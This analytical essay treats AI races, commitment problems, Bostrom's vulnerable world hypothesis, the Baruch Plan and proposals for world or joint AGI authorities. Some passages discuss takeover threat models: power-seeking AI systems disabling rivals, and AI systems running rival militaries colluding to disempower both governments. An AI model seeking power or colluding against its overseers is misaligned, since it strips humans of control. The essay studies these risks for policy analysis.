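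The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the question as a contest between AI systems that seek power for themselves. The first such system tries to disable all others before they can protect themselves. It succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second system is behind the first. If the second is 60 days behind, an attack takes about 6 days to prepare and a defence about 3, the first system almost certainly wins. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes about 30, the second is ready after 18 days, and the chance of a single winner falls to about 0.3 per cent. The time the systems take to become powerful cancels out, provided it is the same for both. More developers would tend to shorten the lag.

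Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several such systems to one. If each system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, a single winner gives humanity a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome, whereas a large population would include some allies. They concede that people could become casualties of wars between the systems. Their argument also depends on the systems' values being largely independent, because a hundred systems may be no better than one if their developers all make the same mistake.

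The model assumes that an attack can permanently disable a rival. Fearon doubts this when the rival has nuclear weapons, and makes his case in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND. An attacker would have to stop nearly every warhead at once, using a plan it could never test. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, move its forces at random, or smuggle warheads into the attacker's cities in advance. Even an excellent weapon design has no military effect until there are factories to build it and crews trained to use it. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, but he thinks there is little left to discuss if people can imagine AI having any power at all.

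His argument is persuasive about the next few years but less so about the longer term, because nobody knows the technology's limits. It also applies only to countries that have nuclear weapons or a reliable promise of protection from a country that does. A country like C could be dominated even if A and B still deterred each other.

Governments may act on their beliefs before anyone finds out who is right. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders expect of AI than on what it can do, so he advises the leading country not to exaggerate AI's military potential. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) similarly reports that, in a series of exercises about the arrival of human-level AI, participants who thought it would benefit whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive American response.

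The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's commitment problem to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state develops it. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think the probability is low. They consider a country more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack to preserve it, though a government today might see a better chance of success, for instance by sabotaging data centres rather than bombing cities.

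### Sharing, guarantees and slower change

The rising state in the example can avoid an attack by sharing the source of its strength. If it shares enough to keep the declining state's later chance of winning at 0.65 instead of 0.3, peace is worth up to 150 points to the declining state, which no longer gains by attacking. Fearon notes that sharing can be in the rising state's own interest. It has less power later but gets up to 50 points in the second period, instead of the 25 it could expect from a war.

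The United States considered sharing its atomic knowledge in 1946. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, its first detailed plan for international control of atomic energy, accepted that the American monopoly could not last and that sharing it would end the monopoly sooner. Congress chose secrecy that year and stopped sharing even with Britain, which tested its own bomb in 1952.

Shared access to AI would have to be hard to withdraw. A government that could only rent a model running in its rival's data centres would lose it as soon as the two quarrelled, so its later chance of winning would still be close to 0.3. Handing over the model itself would solve that problem but add another holder. Mueller also warns that sharing makes a rival less suspicious but better able to attack. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would also raise the declining state's later chance of winning, without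 depending on the leader's generosity.

Guarantees given in advance have a different weakness, which is that the rising state can later gain by breaking them. The declining state needs at least 45 points in the second period to do as well as it would by fighting. If the rising state promises 50, it can later gain 35 by giving only 15. The guarantee is credible only if the rising state would lose more than 35 points by breaking it, for example because other countries would cut off supplies it could not replace. Mueller suggests giving rewards continuously, on condition of good behaviour, so that each side always has something to lose. This helps only while the declining state can still withhold something valuable.

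An early proposal for controlling the bomb relied on physical obstacles as well as promises. In November 1945 Groves and Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science adviser, suggested that the United States voluntarily put its bomb material into a form that would take time to prepare for use. That would have reduced the fear of a sudden attack, but the United States would still have been stronger once the material was ready, so the Soviet Union would still have had reason to build a bomb.

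The remaining remedy is to slow the change down. If the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 0.65 by the second period, it does not attack. It does attack, however, if the decline continues into a third period, also worth 100 points, with chances of 0.8, 0.65 and 0.5. War at the start is then worth 0.8 × 300 − 15 = 225. Waiting is worth at most 215, made up of 100 in the first period and the 0.65 × 200 − 15 = 115 that the state could secure by fighting in the second. Because more of the future is at stake, the first drop must be no more than 10 percentage points to prevent an attack.

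Two contributors to the RAND collection disagree about whether slower AI development would help. Miles Brundage thinks a fast race makes companies and governments careless and could lead to an attack. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is, so faster and more open progress might be safer. The example supports Brundage's view as long as both states know the odds. If they do not, a slow decline gives the weaker side more occasions to fear that a sudden decline has begun, and inspections of each side's progress become more valuable.

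## The case for a single world authority and the replies to it

A rising state could make credible promises to a rival if an authority above both could enforce them. Such an authority could also hold rivals to limits on weapons and close a careless laboratory in any country. This is the attraction of what Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, which could be an elected world government, a superpower that nobody could resist, or a single dominant AI system.

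### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning useful, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck, and people cannot return a ball to the urn once they have drawn it.

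Bostrom's main thought experiment is called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could keep quiet, but other physicists would soon have the same idea, and to persuade them to keep quiet he would have to explain the danger. A government could close the physics departments, but some of the dismissed physicists would work out the reason. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Bostrom expects that extortionists, fanatics and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. Supplier clubs and deterrence would help little, because no club can control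 glass and retaliation does not frighten someone willing to die.

The general argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If technology keeps developing, someone will eventually invent something that makes mass destruction very easy or very tempting.
2. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
3. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
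4. Motives vary. Many people and states follow their own interests, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
5. While these three conditions last, such an invention will almost certainly lead to devastation.
6. Nobody can stop all invention or change everyone's motives.
7. General protection therefore requires extremely effective policing, strong global governance, or both.

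Bostrom calls the conditions in steps 2 to 4 the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half the world's output for over a decade. He says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Better education or medical care might reduce the number of people who want to cause mass destruction, so part of step 6 may seem too pessimistic. But Bostrom estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people a disaster would require. Suppose the number required is equally likely to be in the ones, tens, hundreds, thousands or tens of thousands. Halving the number of willing people would then prevent a disaster only if the number required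 lies between the new total and the old one, which has about a 6 per cent chance.

The remedy depends on the kind of danger.

| Bostrom's example | Why devastation follows | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes (type 1) | The few people who want mass destruction can cause it | Policing that stops nearly all of them, in every country |
| Safe first strike (type 2a) | A powerful state gains by attacking before its rival does | Global governance that can make states disarm |
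| Worse global warming (type 2b) | Billions of people each gain from doing a little harm | Global governance that makes every state restrict the harm |
| Surprising strangelets (type 0) | A physics experiment that careful people judged safe destroys the planet | Neither directly; more caution, if nobody less cautious goes ahead |

Policing would have to be far better than it is now. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use an easily made nuclear weapon whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people, and if police stopped 99 per cent of them, 80 would still attack. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and computers check the recordings for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost about $140 a person per year, less than 1 per cent of the world's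 output. A country that refused to watch its citizens would be a haven for attackers, so somebody would have to impose the system on every state.

Surveillance would do little to stop a state from striking first when it could do so safely. Bostrom suspects that it could even make wars between states worse, because governments with more control over their people have fought bloodier wars. To prevent such strikes, he wants a body that can overrule states, but only on matters where failure would be catastrophic. Under his hypothesis, one dominant superpower could fill this role.

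He also argues that governments may have to build these powers before they see the danger, since a dangerous discovery might leave them only days or hours to respond. They could build a surveillance system and leave it mostly idle, but he accepts that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism".

### The Baruch Plan

An American plan of 1946 was the most serious attempt to put a weapon under a world authority. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* suggests that such a radical idea became respectable because the technology was spectacularly disruptive and world politics was in crisis. It cautions that future technologies may not give such a visible warning before governments have to act.

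In January 1946 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to study atomic controls. Five consultants led by David Lilienthal carried out most of the study. They included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* quotes their conclusion that a ban could not bring security if it relied only on "inspection and similar police-like methods". They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control all the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous activity itself, from mining to making bomb material. States could still do safer work under licence.

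If the authority owns every legal uranium enrichment plant, cheating is easier to recognise because any other plant is a violation. If states may also enrich uranium for power stations, an inspector who finds a plant has to work out what it is for. Los Alamos National Laboratory also mentions the worry that officials without technical knowledge would fail to recognise new threats. The consultants wanted to spread the authority's plants among many countries, so that if one state seized those on its territory, others would have plants too and a balance of power would remain.

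President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. On 14 June, Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. Baruch had added swift penalties for violators, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the controls were working.

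Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Controls would follow, and the veto would remain. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The American plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

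People still disagree about why the plan failed. *This Day In History* describes the original report as partly an attempt to preserve American atomic superiority. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini within six weeks of Baruch's speech, which did not help to show good faith. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that radical schemes can win broad but "tenuous and cynical" support. Others blame Stalin, who had ordered a rapid bomb programme ten months before Baruch spoke. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, concludes more generally that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity.

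The order of the steps would have been a problem even between sincere governments. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory before the United States gave up its bombs. Foreigners surveying for uranium might also have learned the locations of Soviet factories, which American bomber crews badly needed. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The dispute over the veto mattered less. Acheson thought treaty penalties would add little, because the only way to punish a great power for building bombs was to threaten war.

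Stalin was determined to have a bomb, so he would probably have refused even a more generous plan. But nobody can be sure, because the United States never offered one.

### What an unchecked authority might do

Opponents of a single authority can accept that the world is vulnerable and still object that an authority able to stop any state from misusing a technology could also stop any state from resisting its rule. Outsiders have helped to end many tyrannies. Other countries sheltered some of the people who fled Nazi Germany and later defeated it, but nobody would be outside a world authority. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that such a powerful organisation would attract ruthless people, who would fight their way to the top. A good founding charter might therefore protect people only for a time. If the authority had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of falling to a tyrant whom nobody could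 remove, the chance over a century would be about 39 per cent.

A well-meaning authority could still make a disastrous mistake and have no rival to correct it. In 1948 the Soviet government suppressed modern genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's false theories of heredity. Soviet biology began to recover in the 1960s, and could do so quickly because biologists abroad had continued to study genetics. If a world authority had adopted Lysenko's theories, it could have imposed a worldwide ban on the experiments that proved them wrong.

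Rivals might also fight to stop an authority from forming, or to control it. A project that seems likely to rule the world creates an extreme commitment problem, because it cannot credibly promise not to use its power against them later, and several of the states it would threaten have nuclear weapons. Trying to end a dangerous rivalry this way could therefore start the war that the authority was meant to prevent.

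Bostrom lists several of these dangers himself and does not say which side has the better case overall. He suggests reducing them by requiring several independent parties to approve any use of a surveillance system. He also thinks a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

Suppose that over a century the chance of devastation is 20 per cent without an authority and 5 per cent with one, but that the authority has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. If tyranny could not arise without the authority, the authority is worth having only if devastation is at least two-thirds as bad as permanent tyranny. A disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, but the survivors could rebuild, so many people would consider permanent tyranny much worse. The case for an authority is stronger against dangers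 that could kill everyone.

### The chance that a few people take control

Permanent tyranny is also possible without a world authority, because one of several rivals may win. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), by a writer for the research organisation Forethought, estimates about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate, made in November, assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. For someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of both, the estimate adds only about 11.5 percentage points to the overall risk of such an outcome.

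The figure combines direct guesses with a simple model built on more detailed guesses, and the author gives wide ranges, so it is best read as one person's organised judgement. Most of the estimated risk involves heads of government. In the two most likely scenarios, either an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI or a democratic leader joins forces with a leading AI company, perhaps in an AI-enabled coup. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 per cent, because the company's government would probably notice and could stop the company.

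A supporter of world authority could cite this estimate as evidence that rivalry may not keep power divided. But if governments are the main danger, creating the most powerful one in history seems a poor way to guard against it. *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* argues that it hardly matters whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds superintelligence first, since whoever controls it could defeat any opposition. If that is right, people would have to divide control of the system before it became that powerful.

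### The argument from moral diversity

Rule by very few people would also narrow the range of values that shape the future. Suppose one person in 10,000 would use vast power to do good that almost everyone else would overlook. A random group of 25 has a 0.25 per cent chance of including such a person, while a random group of 10,000 has a 63 per cent chance. A real ruling clique would probably be less varied than a random group, because its members choose one another for loyalty.

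Larger groups are also more likely to include someone dangerous. If one person in a million would use a powerful technology to destroy everything, a group of 10,000 people who control it has a 1 per cent chance of including at least one such person, and a group of a million has a 63 per cent chance. The best number of people to hold this power therefore depends on whether one of them could cause a catastrophe alone.

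Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) defends control by a coalition of democracies on the grounds of moral diversity. Going from one ruler to a coalition representing a hundred million people multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while then including everyone else multiplies it by less than a hundred. On this view, most of the gain comes from avoiding autocracy. But the billions of people left out would have good reason to reject a measure that makes their inclusion look like a minor improvement.

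Moral diversity is a better argument against rule by a clique than against a single authority. A world parliament could represent thousands of moral outlooks, while five rival dictators might represent very few.

### Naam's case for plural AI

The computer scientist and novelist Ramez Naam argues for spreading AI widely. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026), he contrasts a single superintelligence, built by trustworthy people before anyone else, with a messy world in which almost everyone has powerful AI. He expects accidents and malicious use in the second world but still prefers it. He argues that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want central control.

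In an interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), Naam adds that wide access helps defenders secure their systems. Competition between several developers makes a monopoly less likely, and open-weight models reduce that risk further. He would also like people to have AI systems from different developers check one another.

Rod Deyo, a reader of Naam's July essay, objected that diversity isn't automatically good, and asked readers to imagine "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". History is also weaker evidence than Naam suggests. Suppose people have made 1,000 major inventions without drawing a black ball. If each invention had a 0.3 per cent chance of being one, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of that record. At that rate, the next 200 inventions would have a 45 per cent chance of including at least one black ball.

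AI systems may not be dependable checks on each other either. Cotra points out that developers are likely to train them in broadly similar ways. If the systems running the American and Chinese armed forces both turned against their owners, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could gradually lose influence without AI systems turning against them.

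Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself "could pose a material extinction risk". So he and Bostrom disagree mainly about how likely a black ball is, and tests of AI systems could provide some evidence on that question before a catastrophe happens.

### Limited authorities and joint projects

Many arrangements are possible between Naam's two futures. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes from the Baruch Plan that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. The table compares the premises behind four approaches.

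| Approach | Is a devastating invention likely enough to plan for? | Can rivals contain it without a common authority? | Who restrains the authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General world authority | Yes, in any field | No | Only its own internal rules |
| Authority for one technology | Yes, in that field | Not in that field | States, which keep their other powers |
| Joint AI project | Yes, in AI | No, because they would race | The project's members |
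| Plural AI | Nobody has shown this | Yes, for the most part | There is no authority to restrain |

An authority for one technology could have quite limited powers. Bostrom suggests that governments could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. An international body could license those companies and have no power over anything else. If it abused its position, states would still have the armies, money and courts to resist. But the body could protect people only against a danger that someone had foreseen, and it would be no use once DNA-making machines were as easy to build as the bomb in Bostrom's thought experiment.

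In a joint project, several countries would build a dangerous technology together and monitor one another from inside it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would agree to stop training the most advanced models outside the project.

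The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, so it could take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could block these decisions but not pass them alone. The other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them, so all nine together would have 67 per cent, just enough to pass a major decision.

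Physical safeguards would back up the votes. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six would have to agree to unlock it. An American government that wanted to seize the model would then need five partners. If each of the other eight founders had an independent 20 per cent chance of going along, the chance of at least five doing so would be about 1 per cent. But their decisions would not be independent, because most of them rely on American protection. American troops could also disable the switches in American data centres, and encryption would not protect the model wherever it was unlocked for use.

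China would not be a founder, although the project would encourage it to join. Countries that stayed out but stopped training advanced models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of its profits and a promise to respect their sovereignty. The project would exclude all other non-members from trade in AI. This deal offers China more than the chip controls do, but the promise about sovereignty has the same weakness as any promise from a rising power. Forethought acknowledges that outsiders who expect the project to become a world government might steal its models, cut corners on safety or attack it. The note supports such a project only tentatively and raises concerns about bureaucracy as well as concentrated power.

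The founding treaty would be temporary, with a permanent one due within five years of success or by 2045, whichever came sooner. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) cites the precedent of Intelsat, which several governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes and accepted a limit of 40 per cent under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973. It could accept that limit because a majority share in some satellites had never given it the power to overrule its partners on everything else, as a majority share in a superintelligence might.
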